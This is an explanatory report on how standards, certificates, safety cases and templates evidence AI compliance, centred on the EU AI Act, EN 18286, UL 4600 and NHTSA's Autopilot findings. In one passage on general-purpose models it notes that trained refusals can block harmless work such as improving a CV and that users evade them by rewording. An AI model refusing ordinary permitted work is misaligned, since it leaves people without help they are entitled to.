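# Technical standards, certification and regulatory templates for AI systems: what they can and cannot verify

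## What standards, certificates and templates are meant to show

Companies that sell AI systems increasingly have to show regulators and customers that a system is safe and keeps to the purpose it is sold for. The evidence is usually compliance with a technical standard, a certificate from an outside body that has examined the company's work, or a completed official template. Engineers and regulators developed these tools for machinery, toys and medical devices, where laboratory tests can establish much about a product before it leaves the factory. The tools suit AI systems less well, because an AI system's behaviour comes from training data, depends heavily on what users enter, and can change with an update. The European Union has gone furthest in writing the tools into AI law. Its AI Act of 2024, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, combines standards, assessments and templates in one system.

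### The vocabulary

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications. The AI Act calls the company the *provider* because it develops the system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. An employer that uses the software is a *deployer*. The provider has to state the system's *intended purpose*, which is the use it offers the system for, including the context and conditions of use.

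A *technical standard* is an agreed document that sets requirements, methods or terms for a product, process or organisation. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the EU's general law on standardisation, defines standards as voluntary, although a contract or another law can make one hard to avoid. Many AI standards are *management-system standards*, which concern how an organisation runs its processes, so a company can follow one and still ship software that ranks applicants badly.

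A *test* measures how the system behaves on chosen inputs. In an *audit*, someone reads records and interviews staff to check whether the organisation followed a standard or its own procedures. The auditor may never run the software. A *certificate* is an independent body's written statement that something meets stated requirements. A *declaration* is the same kind of statement made by the provider, who is legally responsible for it. A *template* is a form with fixed headings. The AI Act has one for the public summary of training content that every provider of a *general-purpose AI model* (a model that can do many tasks and be built into many systems) must publish. A completed form proves that someone wrote something under each heading, but not that the entries are true.

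*Conformity assessment* is any procedure, whether testing, inspection, audit or declaration, that shows that something meets stated requirements. Two certificates with the same logo can cover different requirements, such as the accuracy of the ranking software or how the company holds its risk meetings, so a buyer learns more from the scope line than from the logo.

It also matters who does the assessing. In a *first-party* assessment, the provider checks its own work. In a *second-party* assessment, the customer checks it, for example when an employer has its own specialists try the software before signing a contract. A *third-party* assessment comes from a body that neither supplies the system nor plans to use it. The provider's engineers know the system best but have the most reason to pass it. An outside body has less reason to be lenient, although the provider usually pays for the assessment,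 and it often sees less of the system.

The bodies that certify and test systems must also be checked. *Accreditation* is official recognition that such a body is competent and impartial in a defined field of work. A *notified body* is an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out third-party assessments under a particular EU law. All of this is meant to produce *assurance*, which is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system will behave acceptably in use.

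### The European method since 1985

The EU's way of using standards is much older than its AI law. In a resolution of 7 May 1985 the Council (1985), the body in which the member states' ministers meet, set out a "new approach" to product rules. Until then the European Community had tried to write technical detail into separate laws for each product, and the ministers wanted to stop the pile from growing. They divided the work:

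- Legislators write only the *essential requirements*, such as the level of safety that a product must reach.
- Standards organisations write the technical specifications that meet those requirements.
- The specifications stay voluntary.
- National authorities must presume that a product made to the standards meets the essential requirements. A manufacturer may go its own way, but then it has to prove that its product complies.

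The ministers did not expect the standards to be infallible. Under the same resolution, a government could take a dangerous product off the market even if it had a certificate. The government then had to report whether the product followed no standard and missed the legal requirements, the manufacturer had applied the standard wrongly, or the standard itself fell short. The last case is awkward because the manufacturer has done everything required of it and the product is still unsafe.

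Regulation 1025/2012 now governs the procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks one or more of three recognised organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to draft a standard in support of a law. A European standard adopted on such a request is a *harmonised standard*. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards for the AI Act, and its membership has caused disputes. According to the Commission, its officials attend as observers and counsellors but do not draft, and each cited standard will carry an annex that maps the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses. The Commission reviews each finished standard against the law and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it satisfies the requirements it aims to cover.

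The citation gives the standard its legal force. A provider that follows a cited harmonised standard enjoys a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must treat it as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. According to the European Commission, the burden then lies on public authorities to disprove conformity. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, so following a cited standard on quality management creates no presumption that a provider meets the Act's accuracy requirement. The presumption also makes a legal challenge harder without adding any new observation of how the system behaves.

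Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, a member state or the European Parliament may object that a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it aims to cover, and must give a detailed explanation. According to a European Parliament summary, the Parliament obtained this right because it makes law on an equal footing with the Council. The Commission consults a committee or other experts, then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation. If the objection comes before citation, the Commission may cite only part of the standard or refuse to cite it. A company, a trade union or a person harmed by the system has no right to object, and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so. The European Commission's *Notification system* web page lists past decisions.

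### Four questions to put to any piece of evidence

It helps to split the question of whether an AI system is "compliant" into four questions, because each requires different evidence.

1. **Does the document exist?** Someone wrote the risk assessment, the instructions or the training-data summary. A reader can settle this by looking.
2. **Did people follow the process?** The staff did what the document describes: they held the reviews, checked the data and fixed what they found. An audit looks for this, mostly through records.
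3. **Did the system behave as required in tests?** It met a stated mark on stated inputs under stated conditions.
4. **Does the system behave as required in use?** It does so with real users and real inputs, this month as well as at launch. Only evidence from use can answer this directly.

A hypothetical example shows how much the answers can differ. The provider of the application-ranking software intends it for filling skilled trade jobs, including electrician jobs. Its documentation is complete. An auditor visits and finds that the team held every risk review on schedule and checked its training data as its procedures require. The team tests the software on 2,000 old applications, 400 of which experienced recruiters had judged suitable. To pass, the software must rank at least 90% of the suitable applications in the top half. It ranks 372 of them there, or 93%.

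A year later the country replaces its electricians' qualification with a new one with a different name. No application in the training data or the test set mentions it, and the software gives it almost no weight. An employer receives applications from 100 suitable electricians. Seventy hold the old qualification, and the software ranks 65 of them in the top half, about the same share as in the test. It ranks only six of the 30 with the new qualification there. In total, 71% of the suitable applicants are in the top half, far below the 90% mark.

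Nobody lied, the documents exist, the staff followed the process and the test result is correct. The failure would be hard to notice, because recruiters who read only the top half never see the people they are missing. The employer would discover it by having someone read a random sample of the low-ranked applications every few months. This kind of check is part of *post-market monitoring*, the provider's collection and review of evidence about a system after it has gone on sale or into use.

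### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

Among the systems the Act permits, *high-risk AI systems* face the strictest requirements. They fall into two groups. The first is the uses listed in Annex III. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. The second is AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as AI-based safety components in robot-assisted surgery. The right-hand column of the table below is an interpretation and does not come from the Act.

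| Article | What the provider must do | Question it mainly raises |
|---|---|---|
| 9 Risk management | Identify, reduce and keep reviewing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse | Did people follow the process? |
| 10 Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data; look for and correct harmful bias | Did people follow the process? |
| 11 Technical documentation | Keep an up-to-date file on design, data, tests and risks from which an assessor can judge compliance | Does the document exist? |
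| 12 Record-keeping | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | Did it behave as required in tests? (The logs later help to answer the question about use.) |
| 13 Information for deployers | Supply instructions that state purpose, performance and known limits | Does the document exist? |
| 14 Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Does it behave as required in use? |
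| 15 Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and hold it over the system's life | Did it behave as required in tests, and does it in use? |
| 17 Quality management | Run a documented system covering design, testing, data, monitoring and responsibilities | Did people follow the process? |

Neither the table nor these articles contain any numbers. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't define what that means for a tool that ranks electricians. This follows the 1985 division of labour, which left the detail to standards. But the Council also wanted essential requirements precise enough for certification bodies to apply them directly where no standard existed. A certifier probably could not apply "appropriate" that way without inventing the threshold itself. The AI Act therefore depends on its standards more heavily than the ministers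 of 1985 intended, and the late arrival of those standards has had large consequences.

### The dates, and the amendment of July 2026

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the high-risk standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, version of 21 October 2026). By that October, one harmonised standard had come out, EN 18286 on quality management, and the rest were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. Providers of those models have a voluntary code of practice, which does not bring a presumption of conformity.

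The high-risk duties would have started to apply on 2 August 2026. Days before that, EU legislators postponed them through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which they adopted on 8 July and which entered into force on 27 July. The current dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring;
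- **2 August 2028** for AI in the regulated products of Annex I.

In the preamble, the legislators gave as their reasons "the delayed preparation of standards" and the late establishment of governance and conformity assessment frameworks in the member states, which together had made compliance more burdensome than expected. A seller who advertises a high-risk system as "AI Act compliant" in late 2026 is therefore describing preparation for duties that do not yet apply, against standards that mostly do not exist yet.

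If a provider has lawfully placed even one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date, it may keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A buyer in 2028 could therefore be choosing between two ranking tools, one subject to the full requirements and the other to none of them because it was first sold in November 2027. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

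The amendment changed a good deal besides the dates. The text as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains several changes that bear on evidence:

- The Commission must ask for standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and with product safety law together. Where product law already protects people equally well, it may limit the Act's own requirements.
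- AI in machinery moves to the machinery regulation, into which the Commission has to write equivalent requirements.
- A component used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.
- The Commission's AI Office becomes the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.
- The Commission loses its power to impose a binding template for post-market monitoring plans and must instead publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027.
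- Smaller firms may use simplified documentation.

Outside the high-risk rules, the amendment bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

The standards system may change before the high-risk duties apply. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement for Regulation 1025/2012 that would cut the average time for making a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The two years that the Commission first allowed for the AI standards looks optimistic against the six-year average. The proposal would also clarify the use of "common specifications", technical requirements that the Commission can adopt when standards are not ready. Under the AI Act, these can also give a presumption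 of conformity. Ola Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), written for the advocacy group OpenForum Europe, lists poor adaptation to fast-moving technologies, especially software, among the present system's weaknesses. The replacement was still a proposal on 3 December 2026, when three associations of smaller firms, SBS, SMEunited and EBC, published their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which asked for a stronger voice in it.

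### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

Other large jurisdictions use the same tools differently. In the United States, the main federal document is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023 as voluntary guidance with no accompanying certificate. Some states go further. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and explain how they build national and international standards into it. The British government's roadmap for third-party AI assurance, published in September 2025, starts with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for people who assess AI systems, and leaves formal certification of those people for later. China makes some of its standards compulsory, including one that took effect in September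 2025 and prescribes how online services must label AI-generated content. Providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

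## Stating the system's purpose and the claims to be shown

An assessor cannot judge whether an AI system is good enough without knowing what people will use it for. Software that ranks electricians' applications well might rank nurses' applications badly. A recruiter who uses the ranking to decide what to read first takes a smaller risk than one who lets the software send out rejections. A certificate therefore supports only the use that the assessor examined. A provider has to write down that use, and the claims it intends to prove about the system in that use, before it can sensibly choose a standard or a test.

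### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by everything the provider says about its use in the instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. Authorities can therefore consider a provider's advertisements as well as its manual, even if the manual is more cautious.

Article 3(13) defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or foreseeable interaction with other systems. Suppose the manual for the application-ranking software forbids automatic rejection, but a busy employer connects the software to its email system and rejects everyone in the bottom half. The provider did not intend this use but could easily have foreseen it, so its risk management has to address it.

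The intended purpose also determines whether a system counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how the Commission interprets the rules. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, by the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt a final text by the end of the year. Anyone who relies on the May draft should check whether the final version has replaced it.

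In the draft, the Commission asks providers to describe the intended use without ambiguity. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the system's purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's own examples or marketing promote it. Finn (2026), in *EU AI Act*, a summary for the law firm Arthur Cox, adds that the provider must classify the system before selling it, whether or not anyone has yet used it in a high-risk way. Finn also notes that a system remains high-risk even if a human takes the final decision, so the rules still apply to the provider of the ranking software when a recruiter makes the choice.

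### Narrowing the conditions of use

Makers of automated vehicles can state a system's conditions of use precisely by defining its *operational design domain*, the set of operating conditions for which engineers designed it. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes this definition from SAE J3016, the car industry's vocabulary for driving automation, and notes that the conditions can include weather, geography, time of day, traffic and road type. Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples. One system drives only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic, in fair weather and where the lane markings are good. The other drives only within a fixed area, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) standardises the categories and format for such descriptions, which makes it easier to compare what two companies mean by "fair weather".

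According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, a developer must show that the vehicle drives safely within the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for example by handing control to a driver. A developer that cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough may need to restrict the conditions further.

Restricting the conditions in which a vehicle may operate can greatly reduce the testing it needs. Suppose engineers distinguish four kinds of weather, three levels of light and three types of road, which makes 36 combinations, and want 1,000 test drives in each. A car for all conditions needs 36,000 drives, while a shuttle that runs only on town streets in dry daylight needs 1,000. But the shuttle stops when it rains, and a commuter who leaves home before dawn in December cannot use it. The shuttle also reaches the limits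 of its domain far more often than the car does, so its ability to detect those limits matters more.

The provider of the ranking software faces the same trade-off. It could limit the tool to ranking electricians who hold the old qualification and apply on a standard form. The tool would then probably do very well in tests but have few buyers.

### The safety case

A purpose and a set of conditions still leave open what the provider has to prove. Engineers often organise the proof as a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. It has four parts:

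- The *top claim* is the conclusion, such as "the shuttle is acceptably safe on town streets in dry daylight".
- *Sub-claims* break it into smaller statements, such as "the shuttle detects pedestrians in time to stop".
- *Evidence* supports each sub-claim. Here it might be the share of pedestrians that the shuttle missed in a test.
- *Assumptions* join the evidence to the claims. One is that the pedestrians in the test resemble the people on the route, including small children and wheelchair users.

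If that assumption is false, the claim about pedestrians can be wrong even though the test result is accurate. Assumptions therefore deserve more of a reviewer's time than they usually get, particularly because a safety case's author is trying to show that the system is safe and has little reason to look for evidence against it.

The best-known standard for safety cases in this field is UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organisation, published in April 2020. It covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, and a third edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* points out that UL 4600 "is not a test", although consumers know the UL mark from tested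 products such as kettles and chargers. Underwriters Laboratories states that the standard sets no pass or fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk, and does not cover road testing.

UL 4600 requires a safety case that covers the vehicle and everything else that contributes to safety. It makes some documents compulsory, such as a log of hazards, and includes long lists of prompts to stop writers from forgetting unusual situations. According to UL, the assessment concentrates on whether the case is reasonably complete and well formed. Under the voting draft of the standard, for example, a manufacturer that claims its vehicle perceives its surroundings well enough must report at least how often the vehicle misses real objects and how often it detects objects that are not there, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021). Beyond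 that, the manufacturer has some freedom in how it supports the claim.

The manufacturer also chooses what "safe" means. Under UL 4600, a vehicle is safe if the risk that remains after precautions is acceptable, and the safety case defines what is acceptable. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes this decision as the responsibility of whoever writes the case. Two manufacturers could therefore follow the standard and accept different numbers of deaths per million miles. A buyer of a vehicle with a UL 4600 safety case should ask to see the top claim and the level of risk it treats as acceptable.

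UL 4600 has a good way to handle assumptions that stop being true. It requires *safety performance indicators*, measurements that warn when part of the case no longer holds. For the shuttle, one indicator could be how often it brakes hard for a pedestrian it detected late. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) found many examples of indicators in the standard and related literature, but often no explanation of how a given indicator contributes to safety. They propose including that explanation in the case and adding further indicators to check that the first ones work as expected.

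### Breaking down "safe and fair for shortlisting"

The same method works for software other than driving systems. Suppose the provider of the application-ranking software wants to claim that it is "safe and fair for shortlisting". No test can settle a claim that vague, so the provider first defines its terms. "Shortlisting" means the software ranks applications for skilled trade jobs in one country, and recruiters read the top half and a random sample of the rest. "Safe" means the software rarely hides a suitable applicant. "Fair" means it does not hide suitable applicants in some groups more often than in others.

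The provider can then write sub-claims. All the figures below are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Can a test settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. At least 90% of suitable applicants reach the top half | 2,000 old applications, 400 of them suitable | Yes, for applications like these |
| 2. The rates for suitable women and suitable men differ by at most five percentage points | The same test, split by sex | Yes, with enough of both |
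| 3. Changing only the name moves an application by at most 1% of the list | 500 applications, each under several names | Yes, for the names tried |
| 4. The software flags a qualification it does not recognise | Applications with new, foreign and made-up qualifications | Yes, for the kinds tried |
| 5. Recruiters read the random sample and correct the ranking | A trial with recruiters, then usage logs | Partly; people may take more care in a trial |
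| 6. Next year's applications will resemble the test set | Monitoring after release | **No** |
| 7. The recruiters who marked the old applications knew who was suitable | Later job performance, known only for people who got a job | **No** |
| 8. Hiding one suitable applicant in ten is acceptable | Reasons, and the views of those affected | **No** |
| 9. Equal rates for suitable applicants is the right meaning of "fair" | Reasons, and discrimination law | **No** |

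Even the testable claims need care when a group is small. If only 40 of the 400 suitable applicants are women, each woman the software misplaces lowers the women's rate by 2.5 percentage points, so two chance errors can account for the whole permitted gap.

Claim 7 is the easiest to overlook, because the test treats the recruiters' judgements as correct. If those recruiters undervalued women, software that copies them will score highly. Claim 9 is a choice between values that can conflict. Suppose 30% of the men and 20% of the women who apply hold the required qualification. If the software shortlists everyone who holds it, it treats qualified men and women alike but shortlists a larger share of the men. Someone who thinks fairness means shortlisting equal shares of male and female applicants will object, and more test data won't resolve the disagreement. The provider has to choose, give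 its reasons and name the person who made the decision.

In the earlier example, claim 6 failed when the country introduced a new electricians' qualification. A provider that had tested claim 4 with made-up qualifications might have found the weakness before selling the software. Writing out the claims is useful partly because it helps people think of new tests.

### What drivers did with Tesla's Autopilot

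Tesla's Autopilot is probably the best-documented case of people using an automated system outside its stated purpose. It combined cruise control that kept a distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. Tesla classed it as "Level 2" automation, which means the driver must supervise it constantly.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed 956 crashes, reported up to 30 August 2023, in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. According to its closing report, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators set 489 of them aside, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not fully engaged. The other 467 fell into three groups:

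- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, and 14 people died.
- In 145 crashes, the car lost its grip, for example on a wet road, and left the road.
- In 111 crashes, the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer by moving the wheel, and the car left the road.

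NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) concludes that foreseeable misuse played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible. It had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these and at least ten seconds in 19. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's reaction, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

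Yet these drivers had met the criteria Tesla's software used to check that they were engaged. A safety case for Autopilot would have needed the sub-claim "the driver is watching the road", and passing Tesla's check was poor evidence for it.

NHTSA put much of the blame on Autopilot's design. The system was easy to switch on and did much of the driving, but had weak checks on the driver. This combination made Tesla an outlier among the manufacturers NHTSA compared. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autosteer resisted and then switched off, while other manufacturers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much.

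The crash counts do not show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall. Tesla mostly received data from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags go off in only 18% of the crashes that police report. NHTSA therefore could not establish a reliable crash rate, and it based its case on how avoidable the crashes were.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, although it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla issues OTA recall to improve Autopilot safeguards*, the update made warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver turned on Autosteer outside controlled-access highways, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had received it, based on figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

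A figure like that is evidence that vehicles received the update, but it doesn't measure whether the update worked. On the day NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened another, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), because of 20 crashes after the update and the results of its own preliminary tests. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it.

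Courts and state authorities then considered Tesla's share of the responsibility. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, in which a driver bent down to look for a dropped phone and hit a parked SUV and the two people beside it. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that a judge upheld the $243 million verdict. The appeal was pending in July 2026, when a business coalition filed a brief supporting Tesla. The coalition argues that the verdict would require manufacturers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). If the courts reject that argument, following industry practice will be a weaker defence against claims of foreseeable misuse.

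In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found that Tesla had used the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleadingly in its marketing. The DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) quotes a line from Tesla's website about trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Under a definition like the AI Act's, which counts sales materials, that line would help to define the system's intended purpose, along with the manual's requirement that drivers pay constant attention. Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in January 2026 it discontinued Autopilot as a standalone product in the United States and Canada, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension* (2026).

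The problem has continued with Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that still needs a supervising driver. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 over more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes, and escalated another in March 2026 over how the system performs in poor visibility. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that in September a member of Congress asked the agency to act on foreseeable misuse, citing 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas. Two months later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths in federal records, but redactions in those records limit what the public can learn about the causes.

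### Systems whose users decide the purpose

Autopilot had a stated purpose, even though drivers departed from it. A general-purpose model can write a poem, summarise a contract or rank electricians, and the user chooses the purpose by typing a request. *Agents*, systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as email and a web browser, make the purpose harder to state because the software chooses many of the steps itself. An employer might ask an agent to fill a vacancy by Friday, and the agent might rank the applicants without being asked to.

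The AI Act handles part of the problem through Article 25, which can transfer a provider's legal duties to someone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. An employer that turns a chat assistant into a CV-ranking tool could take on these duties while knowing very little about the model. The 2026 amendment, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the original provider to supply documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access. But this requirement does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which leaves the employer with no right to the information it needs to meet its duties.

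Finn explains how the draft guidelines apply to agents: if several linked systems together serve a high-risk purpose, the Commission treats them as one, so a provider can't avoid the rules by splitting up the work. This helps when someone has designed the combination, but less when an agent assembles it during a task. *Mind the Gap*, an undated paper from Stanford University, concludes that some assurance methods can already work for narrower applications but are still at an early stage for systems built on large language models.

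One option is to certify each application separately. The CV-ranking tool would have its own purpose, claims and tests, whichever model it runs on, and the evidence would concern the use that can hurt someone. But if 1,000 companies build tools on one model, an update to that model can undermine all 1,000 sets of test results. And an employer who pastes CVs into a chat window will probably never apply for a certificate.

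Certifying the provider's processes avoids that problem, because a single assessment covers how the company tests its models, handles reports of misuse and decides on releases. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models relies largely on such commitments. This kind of assessment can reveal a careless company, but it does not give the employer a figure for how many suitable applicants the tool will miss. The provider's staff may never have thought to test how the model ranks electricians.

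The third approach is to limit the permitted uses, as an operational design domain does for a vehicle. A provider might forbid recruitment uses, or train its model to refuse them. Each excluded use shortens the list of claims to prove. But a written restriction achieves little when the product makes it easy to ignore, as Autopilot's history shows. Trained refusals are stronger, though users can often get round them by rewording a request, and they can block harmless work, such as helping an applicant to improve a CV.

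EU legislators faced this weakness when they banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent. Under the amended Act, a provider breaks the ban if making such images is the system's intended purpose. It also breaks the ban if the system's design makes them a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. An assessor can test whether safeguards hold against a particular set of attempts, but can't test a sentence in the terms of service that way.

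An employer buying a CV tool should put the application-level evidence first, because only that evidence concerns its own applicants. The model provider's process certificate can support a sub-claim, such as that the provider will announce model changes before making them. A general assistant sold without a declared use has no application to certify, so a buyer can only examine the provider's processes and test how well the restrictions hold.

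## Choosing a standard and reading what it requires

Once a provider has written down its system's purpose and the claims it wants to prove, it can look for standards to support those claims. It has to read each standard's clauses, because titles are a poor guide to what a standard requires. A standard on "quality" may contain nothing about how well a system has to work.

The verbs matter most in working out what a standard requires. In European and international standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. A company can ignore every "should" and still conform to the standard. It can also ignore any annex marked "informative", because these contain only explanation and advice.

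### Four kinds of requirement

A "shall" clause can ask for a process, a record, a measurement or a stated value. The examples below come from CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the October 2025 draft of the EU's quality-management standard for AI providers. ("prEN" marks a draft European standard and "EN" a finished one.)

| Kind of requirement | Example clause | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
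| Have a process | 9.5.1: have a process for investigating whether the system caused a serious incident | Whether the process exists and staff use it |
| Keep a record | 7.2.1: keep evidence that staff are competent | Whether the record exists and looks genuine |
| Measure something | 9.4.3: use indicators to track whether the precautions against risk are working | Whether someone took the measurement and chose a sensible method |
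| Reach a stated value | 9.5.1: report a serious incident involving a death within ten days | Whether the result meets the value |

A bad result breaches a clause only if the clause sets a value that the result must meet. A company that measures its software's accuracy every month complies with a clause that requires only measurement, even if the accuracy is poor. Other clauses may require it to act on the finding.

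Most of the draft standard concerns processes and records. Its only fixed numbers are the deadlines for reporting serious incidents: two days if critical infrastructure is involved, 10 days for a death and 15 days for everything else. It sets no numerical limit on how often the system may fail. An auditor can therefore check compliance with nearly all of the standard by reading files and interviewing staff, without running the software.

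Some clauses appear to set a value but let the provider choose it. Clause 8.4.1 requires test plans to include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. The provider of the application-ranking software could set the limit at 90%, or at 70%. When a clause mentions a limit, the reader should check who sets it.

### What EN 18286 contains

EN 18286 is the first finished standard for the AI Act. A formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation worldwide, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, effective 14 October.

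The October 2025 draft may differ in places from the published text, which a provider needs for the actual work. It has seven clauses of requirements:

- **Clause 4** makes the provider decide which AI systems its quality system covers, identify the laws that apply and write a strategy for complying with them.
- **Clause 5** makes top management set a quality policy and assign responsibilities.
- **Clause 6** covers planning and the quality objectives for each AI system.
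- **Clause 7** covers staff, skills and communication with authorities.
- **Clause 8** covers the product itself, including risk management, design, testing, data, technical documentation and instructions.
- **Clause 9** covers suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after release and serious incidents.
- **Clause 10** makes the provider review the quality system regularly.

The draft standard defines "quality" narrowly, as fulfilling regulatory requirements, so a provider's quality system could be excellent by this definition even if its customers were dissatisfied. The draft notes that ISO 9001, the general quality-management standard, also takes customers' expectations into account.

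A buyer should check that the product it wants is on the provider's list of covered systems. Even then, the quality-system documents won't describe that product, because clause 4.5.1 requires them to be common to all the covered systems. If a company sells 20 hiring tools, the same quality manual describes how it manages all 20. Information about one of them, such as a tool that ranks electricians, belongs in that tool's technical documentation.

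Clause 8 distinguishes *verification*, which shows that a system meets its specified requirements, from *validation*, which also shows that those requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. The ranking software passed verification because it put 93% of suitable applicants in the top half, above the required minimum of 90%. Validating it also requires checking whether 90% was a sensible minimum, and whether good results on old applications are a reliable sign that the tool will work well for the employers who will use it.

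A provider that follows the draft of EN 18286 will have someone responsible for complaints, a procedure for investigating failures and a duty to fix what it finds. These should help it notice a problem with electricians' applications sooner, but they don't limit how many applicants the software may miss in the meantime. The draft therefore supports more modest expectations than those of the organisations behind it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard "changes everything", and its *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, the European consumer organisation that took part in the drafting, expects stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI.

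### Which duties the presumption covers

Annex ZA, the part of a harmonised standard that maps its clauses to the law, is the most useful page for anyone who wants to know what the presumption of conformity is worth. In the October 2025 draft, its table lists:

- the 13 elements of a quality-management system in Article 17(1), although the element on risk management counts only if the provider's risk-management system complies with Article 9;
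- post-market monitoring under Article 72;
- the first sentence of Article 11(1), under which a provider must draw up technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date.

The table marks Article 17(2), which lets a provider adapt its quality system to its size, as "not covered". It omits Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15, so following EN 18286 gives a provider no presumption of conformity with the requirements on data, human oversight or accuracy.

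There is also some doubt about whether the presumption in Article 40 of the Act covers Article 17. When the European Commission revised its request for the standards in 2025, it described the presumption as applying to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. The draft standard's own list of the Act's essential requirements also leaves out quality management, the subject of Article 17. On this reading, the presumption would cover only one item in the table, a single sentence of Article 11.

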